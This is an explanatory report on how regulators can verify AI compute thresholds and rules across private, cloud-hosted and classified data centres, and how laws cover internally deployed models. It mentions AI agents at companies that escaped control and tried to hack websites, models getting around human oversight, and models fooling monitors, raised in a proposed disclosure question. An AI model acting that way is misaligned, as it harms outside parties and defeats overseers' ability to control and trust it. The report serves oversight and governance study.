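# Verifying and enforcing AI rules in private, cloud-hosted and classified computing facilities

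## What regulators can and cannot see of AI computing

Companies and governments train and run AI models in data centres, which are buildings that house, power and cool large numbers of computer chips. Most of these buildings are private, and some are secret. The European Union, China and California have put binding rules on AI, covering areas such as testing, transparency and acceptable use, and researchers are working out how states could check one another's compliance with a treaty. Anyone checking compliance needs to know what a developer computed, on which machines and with what result. Outsiders can observe some evidence of this, mainly the buildings and their power lines. They have to learn the rest from the people inside, or from equipment that those people agree to install.

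### The machines and the work they do

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which, unlike an ordinary processor, can do many calculations at the same time, according to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress. Google designs its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used GPU. Under the method in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s, since each can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one task, and a workload is a job that runs on a cluster.

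Training makes a model by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a user's question. The same cluster can often do both, so it can be hard to tell what a building is for. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time.

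"Compute" means the computing work that goes into training or running a model, or the capacity to do that work. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, a finding of the International AI Safety Report 2026 that the legal blog Inside Privacy relays. To get a feel for the number, take an H100, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and suppose that a training run gets 40% of that out of it:

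30,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 8.64 million seconds (100 days) ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

Some laws set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which duties apply to a model. Counting the FLOP of a real model is complicated, however.

### Three settings

An authority's view of a workload depends on who owns the machines, who runs the workload and who may enter the building.

| Setting | Owner of the machines | Who runs the workload | Who may enter |
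|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data centre | The developer or its parent company | The developer | Its staff and contractors; inspectors need an invitation or a legal power |
| Rented cloud capacity | A cloud provider, which rents computing capacity to customers | The customer, over a network | The provider's staff, and customers only by arrangement |
| Classified facility | A government, or a company that works for one | Government users or cleared contractors | People with security clearance and permission |

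*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that companies' share of the total AI supercomputer performance in its dataset rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The true shift may be larger, because companies publish less about their machines than universities and governments do. Epoch AI estimates that just five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025.

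The owners of computing facilities are often not the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use, while Google splits its chips between its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, other internal work and outside customers. These arrangements change quickly. Anthropic now plans data centres of its own, according to a report on its stock-market filing (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). One site can also be private and cloud-hosted at the same time. In a filing quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), SpaceX stated that it was training its own model, Grok 5, at its Colossus II data centre while renting capacity there and at its sister site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. An inspector at Colossus II could hardly tell by looking which company was using which racks.

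When a customer rents computing power from a cloud provider, the provider knows how many chips the customer rented, for how long and who paid, while the customer knows which model, data and code it ran. In a developer's own data centre, one company holds all of this information, so a regulator has fewer records to compare but also only one party to ask.

Classified facilities divide knowledge further because some belong to the state and others to companies. Los Alamos National Laboratory moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network and then ran an OpenAI model on it for national security research (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Amazon has run a cloud region for top secret work since 2014, and in November 2025 it announced nearly 1.3 gigawatts of new capacity across its classified and unclassified government regions. In May 2026 the US War Department (formerly the Defense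 Department) announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 is the standard for classified data in the cloud, and Level 7 covers top secret and other highly sensitive information (DefenseScoop, 2026).

The developer of a model may see little of what happens at such a site. When Anthropic's Claude first ran on the department's classified networks, Palantir and Amazon Web Services operated the software platform and the cloud beneath it, Fortune (2026) reported. Under a plan that The Decoder described in March 2026, the department would train models on classified data in accredited data centres and admit the developers' staff only in rare cases, with clearance. If a regulator then questioned the developer, the developer might honestly not know the answer.

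### Why regulators look at compute, and what they miss

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware, giving four reasons.

Compute is detectable because large-scale AI takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was about 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm or dataset once others have copied it. It is quantifiable, since chips have known specifications and people can count them. Finally, few firms supply it. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Nvidia's share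 of data-centre GPU design was above 90% when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Google and Amazon have since become substantial chip designers too, but chips from just five firms (Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei) make up the vast majority of dedicated AI computing power, by Epoch AI's count.

Computing power is much harder to measure from outside a facility than from inside. Sastry and colleagues write that it "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", which is about right for someone with access to the machine hall or the sales records. But developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI infers the totals from power capacity, spending and press reports. Its 90% interval for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A regulator without the power to demand records should not expect to produce a more precise estimate.

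Even an exact count would omit most of what AI rules usually cover, including the purpose of the work. Most AI chips do not serve the best-known developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Finding a large data centre therefore does not identify the models inside it, as Sastry and colleagues concede. To identify them, the owner would have to monitor and report how customers use the machines, which raises privacy problems.

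Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, which is why compute thresholds are attractive. But data and algorithms also matter, and some specialised systems perform impressively with far less compute than a frontier model, so compute alone is not enough to determine what a model can do. Safeguards are even harder to detect from compute use. A filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon adds little to the computing needed to run a large model, so nobody could infer its presence from a facility's electricity use.

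Testing the products a company sells to the public fills part of this gap. But it misses unreleased models that the company uses internally, and a dishonest developer might recognise the tester's account and serve it a better-behaved model.

### Verification, enforcement and the four questions

Verification means establishing whether someone is following a rule, and enforcement means compelling compliance or penalising violations. In nuclear non-proliferation, different bodies do these two jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects, and it refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. The two jobs can overlap. A chip that blocked forbidden workloads would do both, and an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation. But an authority can be strong in one and weak in the other, for example if it can levy enormous fines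 but cannot detect violations.

Secrecy makes it hard to verify compliance with AI rules. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, describes the ideal as one party showing another that it follows the rules, without exposing the most important secrets of either. A model's weights are one such secret, because a competitor that copied them would have the model.

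Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapted a framework from the nuclear agency to break this problem into parts. They limit themselves to large-scale use of compute, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips over several months, and they assume that operators must declare both their clusters and what they run on them. The derivation is short. Any large-scale use is either declared or undeclared. If a developer declares a use, it can still break the rule in one of two ways: the declaration is false, or it is true and the conduct it describes is forbidden. An undeclared use has to happen somewhere, either on a cluster that the authority knows about or on one that it does not. That gives four questions:

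1. Did the developer produce its declared models and outputs in the way it claims?
2. Do those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the rule requires?
3. Do the declared workloads account for all use of the known clusters?
4. Are there hidden clusters?

If an authority could answer all four questions satisfactorily, it would have ruled out every large-scale violation. In practice each answer has some probability of error, and someone who wants to cheat will look for the weakest one. Suppose that inspectors would catch nine in ten violations of three kinds but only two in ten of the fourth. A rational violator would choose the fourth kind, so the whole system's chance of detection would be about 20%, however good the other checks are. The framework is most useful as a way to judge any proposed method by what it leaves uncovered. For example, *Fingerprinting All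 AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that records a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The paper presents the device as a contribution to the questions about false declarations and unaccounted use, and leaves hidden clusters to other work.

The framework has two acknowledged limits. It does not cover small-scale use, such as running a few copies of a dangerous model. It also takes the rule as given, so a model could be dangerous even if an authority established beyond doubt that it stayed under a set number of FLOP.

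### One company, two sites

Imagine a company called Tarn that owns a data centre with 30,000 H100s and rents another 20,000 from a cloud provider. The law requires a developer to test any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP for its usefulness to weapon-makers, and to release it only if it passes. For a 200-day period, Tarn declares one training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and experiments totalling 0.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at its own site. It declares only inference for customers on the rented machines.

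When Tarn hands over a model for testing, the authority needs evidence that the model came from the declared training run and is the same one now serving customers from the rented cluster. The provider can confirm that Tarn had 20,000 chips for 200 days, but it may not know which model was on them.

Even if everything Tarn declared is true, its model could still fail the weapons test. Someone has to run that test and judge the result, and more information about chips would not help them do so.

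Compute accounting compares the work a site could have done with the work its operator declared. At 40% of peak speed, Tarn's own site could have done about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 200 days, and Tarn has declared 1.7 × 10²⁶. The missing 0.4 × 10²⁶ may be idle time, breakdowns or sloppy records, and on its own it is too little to train a second model above the threshold. But the rented cluster could have done about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP over the same period. If half of its declared inference was really training, that adds about 0.7 × 10²⁶, which together with the missing 0.4 × 10²⁶ is enough for a second model. Baker and colleagues warn that modest violations of different kinds can add up to a large one like this, and suggest leaving a margin of safety by setting the limit for each separate check at, say, half of the overall limit.

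None of this would reveal a third cluster that Tarn kept in an undeclared part of its own building or at another address under a subsidiary's name. Tarn's reports and its known cloud provider's records would both omit it. To find it, the authority would need evidence from chip sales, power connections, satellite images or an employee's account.

A regulator that found a violation on rented machines would still have to decide whom to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the provider to report what it can reasonably detect, so that failing to report would count against it.

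An authority applying a rule therefore has to define what the rule covers, obtain reports, check them, find the machines, establish what ran on them, and act on any violation. The definition has to come first, because without it nobody knows what to declare. Some of the checking can happen in parallel. For example, the authority can search for hidden clusters while it audits the known ones.

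## Setting a compute threshold that can be checked

A developer needs to know whether a law covers its model before spending months training it. This rules out some otherwise sensible definitions, such as any model able to help someone build a weapon, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. The EU and three American states instead start from the total FLOP used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance.

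### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act places basic duties, such as documentation, on developers of "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, including safety evaluations and incident reports. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Under a rough test in the Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

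A developer can contest the presumption by offering benchmark results or forecasts to show that its model falls short of the legal test, which is whether the model's capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rebut the presumption by citing its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risk. The Commission can also designate a model that used less than 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

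The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a broad, general model with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that much. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have additional duties, including publishing a safety framework, and only they face the Act's civil penalties.

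New York and Illinois have adopted the same two numbers, in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's original 2025 text covered developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, and also covered some smaller models derived from them, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), replaces the spending test with California's revenue test and exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. Illinois followed in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

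The 10²⁶ figure appeared earlier in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they trained the model mainly on biological sequence data. It also required reports on any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

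### Counting from the model and from the hardware

The Commission's guidelines describe two ways to estimate training compute. The first uses the design of the model. For a large language model in which every parameter (another word for a weight) works on every piece of text:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 34 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.4 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over the American threshold.

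The formula is easy to misapply because many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. DeepSeek's technical report for its V3 model gives 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are used for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Using 37 billion in the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, while using 671 billion gives 6.0 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. The lower figure is correct, but an authority could not tell without knowing the model's internal design.

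The second method uses the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training work. At 40% utilisation, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second:

- One chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.46 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day.
- 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes 10²⁶ ÷ (3.46 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.89 million chip-days.
- On 30,000 chips, that is about 96 days.

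The answer moves a good deal with utilisation:

| Utilisation | Chip-days for 10²⁶ FLOP | Days on 30,000 chips | FLOP from 30,000 chips in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.86 million | 129 | 0.78 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 2.89 million | 96 | 1.04 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 2.31 million | 77 | 1.30 × 10²⁶ |

A single model trained on 30,000 H100s for 100 days could fall on either side of California's compute threshold. To determine which side it was on, an inspector who had established those figures would still need the operator's performance logs and the precision of the arithmetic. Precision matters because an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts all operations equally.

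Even honest developers' compute estimates will be somewhat off. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a developer could properly report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP when it had actually used 1.04 × 10²⁵. A discrepancy of that size near the threshold is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

The two methods are more useful together because they draw on different records. A developer that understated its training tokens would also have to explain how it used its chips for the rest of the time.

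### What counts as training

Developers do a lot of computing outside the main training run. They generate synthetic data with existing models, run experiments that fail, and continue to train the resulting model through fine-tuning (training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. The developer does not have to count safety tests, failed experiments whose results it discards, or research that helps only by teaching its staff something. The Californian Act's count includes the original training run and later "material modifications", but the Act does not mention synthetic data or failed experiments.

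To see how much this matters, suppose that Tarn, the imaginary company with 30,000 H100s, trains a new model:

| Work | FLOP | Commission's guidelines | California's Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 0.80 × 10²⁶ | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.15 × 10²⁶ | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 0.10 × 10²⁶ | Counts | Not mentioned |
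| Failed experiments | 0.30 × 10²⁶ | Does not count | Not mentioned |

Tarn used 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the Commission's method. Its total under the Californian text is 0.95 × 10²⁶ on the narrowest reading and 1.35 × 10²⁶ on the widest, so whether the Act covers Tarn depends on a point the legislature did not address.

An authority with access only to chip records would see the total of 1.35 × 10²⁶ but could not break it down. The total is still useful as an upper limit on training compute. If the most computing a company's chips could have done is below the threshold, the company cannot have trained a covered model from scratch on those chips, whatever the accounting rules. This limit is much easier to check than the exact figure, and it clears most organisations immediately.

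A compute threshold is harder to check when a developer starts from a model that someone else trained, because the check takes records from two companies and one of them may be outside the authority's reach. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer builds into its model counts toward the new model's total. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that only modifies another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, and the original carries systemic risk, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

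### Why a fixed number loses its grip

Over time, a compute threshold can cover too many models, because chips get cheaper and ordinary developers reach what was once the frontier. It can also start to miss dangerous models, because developers learn to get more capability from each FLOP.

The EU already has the first problem. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is higher, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models above it will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

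DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, illustrates the second problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed it among the noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, whose main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Later training and synthetic data would add to that, but R1 would reach the EU's threshold only if they took twice as much compute as the main run. On compute alone, the EU test would probably have missed one of the most capable models of its time, and the Californian test would have missed it by a wide margin.

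Distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs so that it picks up some of the large model's abilities, makes the gap wider. Suppose the 500-billion-parameter model above generates a trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a model with 30 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes about 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 10²⁴ FLOP, and training on them takes another 1.8 × 10²³. The total is just over 1% of the compute used to train the large model. The Commission's guidelines leave the large model's training out of the count. New York's 2025 text covered distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million, but the amended law has no such clause.

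Finally, developers can improve results by using more compute for inference, for instance by letting a model reason at length before it answers. The same 500-billion-parameter model uses about 10¹⁵ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times that to write 100,000. None of this adds to its training compute unless the developer trains on the output. A test based on training therefore leaves out the half of OpenAI's compute that went to inference in 2025. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses a limit on training compute as one of its main examples, but concedes that future agreements may have to focus on inference or later training instead.

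Raising the threshold solves only the first problem and makes the second worse. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. A review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April the Commission had not committed to an update.

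California's procedure is slower. Its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can adopt them. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General write the definitions directly, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### Other triggers

California's Act provides good criteria for judging any alternative. When the department reviews the definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how complex that decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

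| Trigger | Example | What an authority must observe | Can the developer know before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU and state thresholds | Chips, time, utilisation and which work counts | Usually |
| Spending on compute | New York's 2025 text | Invoices or market prices, and what the money bought | Usually |
| Company revenue | The states' $500 million test | Accounts of the company and its affiliates | Yes |
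| Measured capability | Designation by the Commission | The model itself and credible test results | No |
| Facility size | The 2023 order's cluster test | Chips and network at a site | Yes |

Revenue is the easiest of these to check, because companies already keep accounts for tax authorities and investors. It is also the least connected to danger, since a new laboratory with billions from investors and few customers could train a frontier model and still legally count as a small company. The states therefore use revenue only to decide which frontier developers get the heavier duties.

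Spending is closer to the activity, but it depends on prices. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a cost above $100 million at average cloud prices, according to the California Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis. In the worked example, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, so the run would meet the cost test only if an H100 rented for more than about $1.44 an hour. A fall in rental prices could exempt a model from the law without making it any safer.

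Most of these laws are mainly concerned with capability, and a capability test would catch both R1 and a dangerous distilled model. But someone has to obtain the model, run the right tests and make sure that nobody has tampered with the results. Scher and Thiergart judged the science of such evaluations to be in its early stages. A capability test also comes too late to determine what a developer must do during training.

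A threshold based on facility size suits an authority that has to work from outside, since it can look for large sites without knowing anything about the models. But a large site may be used only to answer customers' questions, and a developer may split one training run across several smaller sites. At 40% utilisation, a site with 5,000 H100s would take 579 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, while ten such sites working together efficiently would take 58 days.

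### Thresholds as a first filter

Compute thresholds are defensible despite most of these objections if they are used only to decide whom to look at first. Bommasani and colleagues call them "often imperfect but necessary tools". The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but still considers it the most suitable criterion at present. Training compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number, and developers have to plan it before training anyway. No developer would use 2.9 million chip-days without knowing it, so a small firm or university department can usually rule itself out without hiring a lawyer.

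The EU's design fits this role best because the Commission can exempt a model above the threshold if its developer argues successfully for that, and can designate a dangerous model below it. Both corrections require judgments about capability, but only for a few models. The states have no equivalent power to cover a dangerous model below 10²⁶ operations. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California faces as it implements its law.

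An authority may not notice when the filter fails. If developers were understating their compute to stay below the threshold, the obvious sign would be a cluster of models just under it. But a Californian developer whose model used 9 × 10²⁵ operations doesn't have to report to the state under the Act, so the state doesn't receive the figures it would need to spot a cluster. The EU is better placed because developers of general-purpose models below 10²⁵ FLOP must still keep documentation that its AI Office can request, although some open-source models are exempt.

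## Covering models used only inside the company that built them

Many AI rules apply only once a company sells a model or opens it to outsiders, so a developer that never releases a model can have few duties even if the model exceeds every compute threshold. Companies often start using a model internally long before they release it. Pistillo notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025) that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before the public did. A company may also never release a model.

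### Why product law starts at release

Most product law is written on the assumption that a company designs a product, finishes it and then sells it. It makes sense for legal duties to begin at the sale, because a sale is hard to hide and exposes the buyer to the risk. Starting there also leaves the company free to experiment in its own laboratory. After release, customer complaints, researchers' tests and journalists' reviews provide evidence about the product.

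Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that AI laws inherited three assumptions from this tradition: development ends before use begins, the danger comes from outside users, and duties should therefore start at market entry. These assumptions don't fit a model used only by its developer, because engineers are still changing it while it is in use, its users are employees, and it never enters a market. In some other industries, regulators step in before anything is sold. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their trial protocols before testing begins.

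### What unreleased models already do

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, The Decoder reported. In December Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the counterexample, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Outsiders learned what these models could do because the companies chose to publicize it. A company whose unreleased model was unusually good at breaking into computers could choose not to disclose that.

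Developers also use such models for everyday work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the figures that companies have volunteered. Some of these figures cover AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. They led 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that the agent did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the result. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Each company chose its own measures, so the figures are hard to compare.

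A model used only inside a company can still put outsiders at risk. Staff often use versions without the refusals and filters that customers get, and they may let a model edit code or start training runs. According to Pistillo and colleagues, 2026's first serious real-world cases of companies losing control of AI agents arose from internal use. Some of these agents tried to hack government websites and other companies.

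Important internal work can also be tiny by the standards of a training threshold. To resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens, Pistillo and colleagues report. Suppose that the model used 500 billion parameters for each token, like the imaginary one in the earlier examples. Writing the tokens would then have taken about:

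2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹¹) = 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP

This is only about 0.1% of 10²⁶ FLOP, though it excludes reading the agents' inputs. Roughly 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could do this much computation in 88 hours.

### Three gaps and a circle

Kwon and Casper examined the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, the California and New York laws, and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They identified three gaps.

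The scope of the laws is unclear. A model that writes the code for its successor is both doing productive work and taking part in research, so a company can plausibly describe it as either a working tool or an experiment.

The laws also provide for assessing a system at fixed points, whereas an internal system keeps changing. Customers want a stable version of a product, but a company can retrain its own tool every week, connect it to other models, or split it into several variants. Each change may look minor, even if together they make the system far more capable than the assessed version.

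Finally, authorities lack information. They cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them.

This last gap creates a circular problem. Normally an authority establishes that the law covers a company's activity, demands information about it, judges whether the company complies, and penalises it if not. Whether the law covers an internal model depends on the model's training compute, capabilities and uses, which only the company knows. The authority needs these facts to establish coverage, but it can demand them only from companies it already knows are covered.

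Internal models are hardest to find at a company that nobody suspects of building them. OpenAI is known to train frontier models, and an authority can often estimate from a company's chips whether it could have crossed a compute threshold. A law can also require companies to identify themselves, as New York's does through registration. But a list of companies doesn't show which models each one uses internally. A company that ignores the duty to register is also no easier to find, so the authority still needs outside evidence or an employee willing to report it.

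### The EU: own use, research and Recital 97

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is roughly a model plus the software that lets it do things. The Act applies to anyone who places a system on the EU market or puts one into service in the EU, but for general-purpose models, Article 2 lists only placing on the market.

"Placing on the market" means making something available on the EU market for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". So a developer that gives its staff in Dublin an AI research assistant seems to have put a system into service. It is harder to say whether the developer has also placed the underlying model on the market, which matters because the heavier duties for systemic risk attach to the model.

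Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo finds this the most persuasive basis for covering internal models, since a model can do little research until someone connects it to code, tools and computing power. Without Recital 97, the Act could cover a weak, specialised system that a company uses in-house but not its most capable general model. The Commission's guidelines also list use for "internal processes" among their examples of placing a model on the market.

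A developer has two replies. The weaker one relies on another part of Recital 97, which exempts a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which seems to rule out this defence for a frontier model.

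The developer of an automated researcher would do better to reply that the model is for research. Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". An authority could answer that, under Recital 97, the model was placed on the market when staff began using it in a working system, so the exclusion no longer applied. Pistillo's revised commentary of May 2026 still treats the coverage of internal models as an open question.

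Two further exemptions are probably narrower than they look. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system is put into service. On Pistillo's reading, internal use counts as putting a system into service, so the exemption ends when either internal use or release begins. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Recital 25 contrasts this with "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither term.

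Pistillo draws the line between scientific and product research from the EU's chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. The law counts scaling up a production process as product research. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception would be exempt, but a model that helps to train the next commercial model would not. The analogy is useful but far from decisive, because research can be scientific even on an enormous scale, as at CERN's particle collider, and a general discovery about how models learn may end up in a product.

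Geography may matter more than these definitions. If a developer runs a model on US servers, only for staff in the US, it can argue that it has supplied nothing in the EU. But Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, so on Pistillo's reading, sending the model's research results to colleagues in Dublin could bring the system under the Act.

Whether an internal model counts as placed on the market affects how much the EU's AI Office learns about it. Under the code of practice, which developers can sign as a way to comply with the Act, signatories write a detailed report on each model they place on the market. If an internal model does not count, Kwon and Casper find that the office would mainly receive the company's general safety framework, along with reports of any serious incidents.

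### California and New York: "extensively"

The two states' laws clearly cover internal use. Both define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, and add separate duties for internal use. A large frontier developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must review its risk assessments before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also send the state a confidential summary of its internal-use risk assessments every three months. Under California's Act, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and a developer can set another reasonable schedule by writing to that office.

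Neither law defines "extensively". As Kwon and Casper point out, it could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how many other systems it connects to or how far the company relies on it. A model can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. Five thousand employees might use one model to edit emails, while another has only twenty users but runs experiments all night. A developer that wanted to postpone its review could describe the first few months as a trial. The vagueness matters less than it might, however, because the duty to send summaries does not depend on the word.

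The summaries are also hard to check. An earlier version of the California bill would have made developers publish their assessments of internal models, but legislators replaced this requirement with confidential summaries, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final Act also exempts the summaries from the state's public records law, according to the Legislature's digest. Secrecy protects research plans and security details and may make developers more candid, but it prevents outside experts from spotting false statements. The state does not receive the test data or logs behind the summaries, and Kwon and Casper found no independent mechanism in either law for checking them.

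Nor do the laws specify what a useful summary contains. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose four subjects: capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Their more concrete questions include:

- What share of the company's internal inference goes to internally deployed models?
- Do the models usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
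- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- Has the company tested whether a model can consistently fool its monitors?

They suggest reporting benchmark scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They also define an internally deployed model by the sensitive work it does, whether or not customers can use it too. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could remove a model from the category by releasing it, while its staff kept using it with more permissions and fewer safeguards.

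### Federal bills and the meaning of "deploy"

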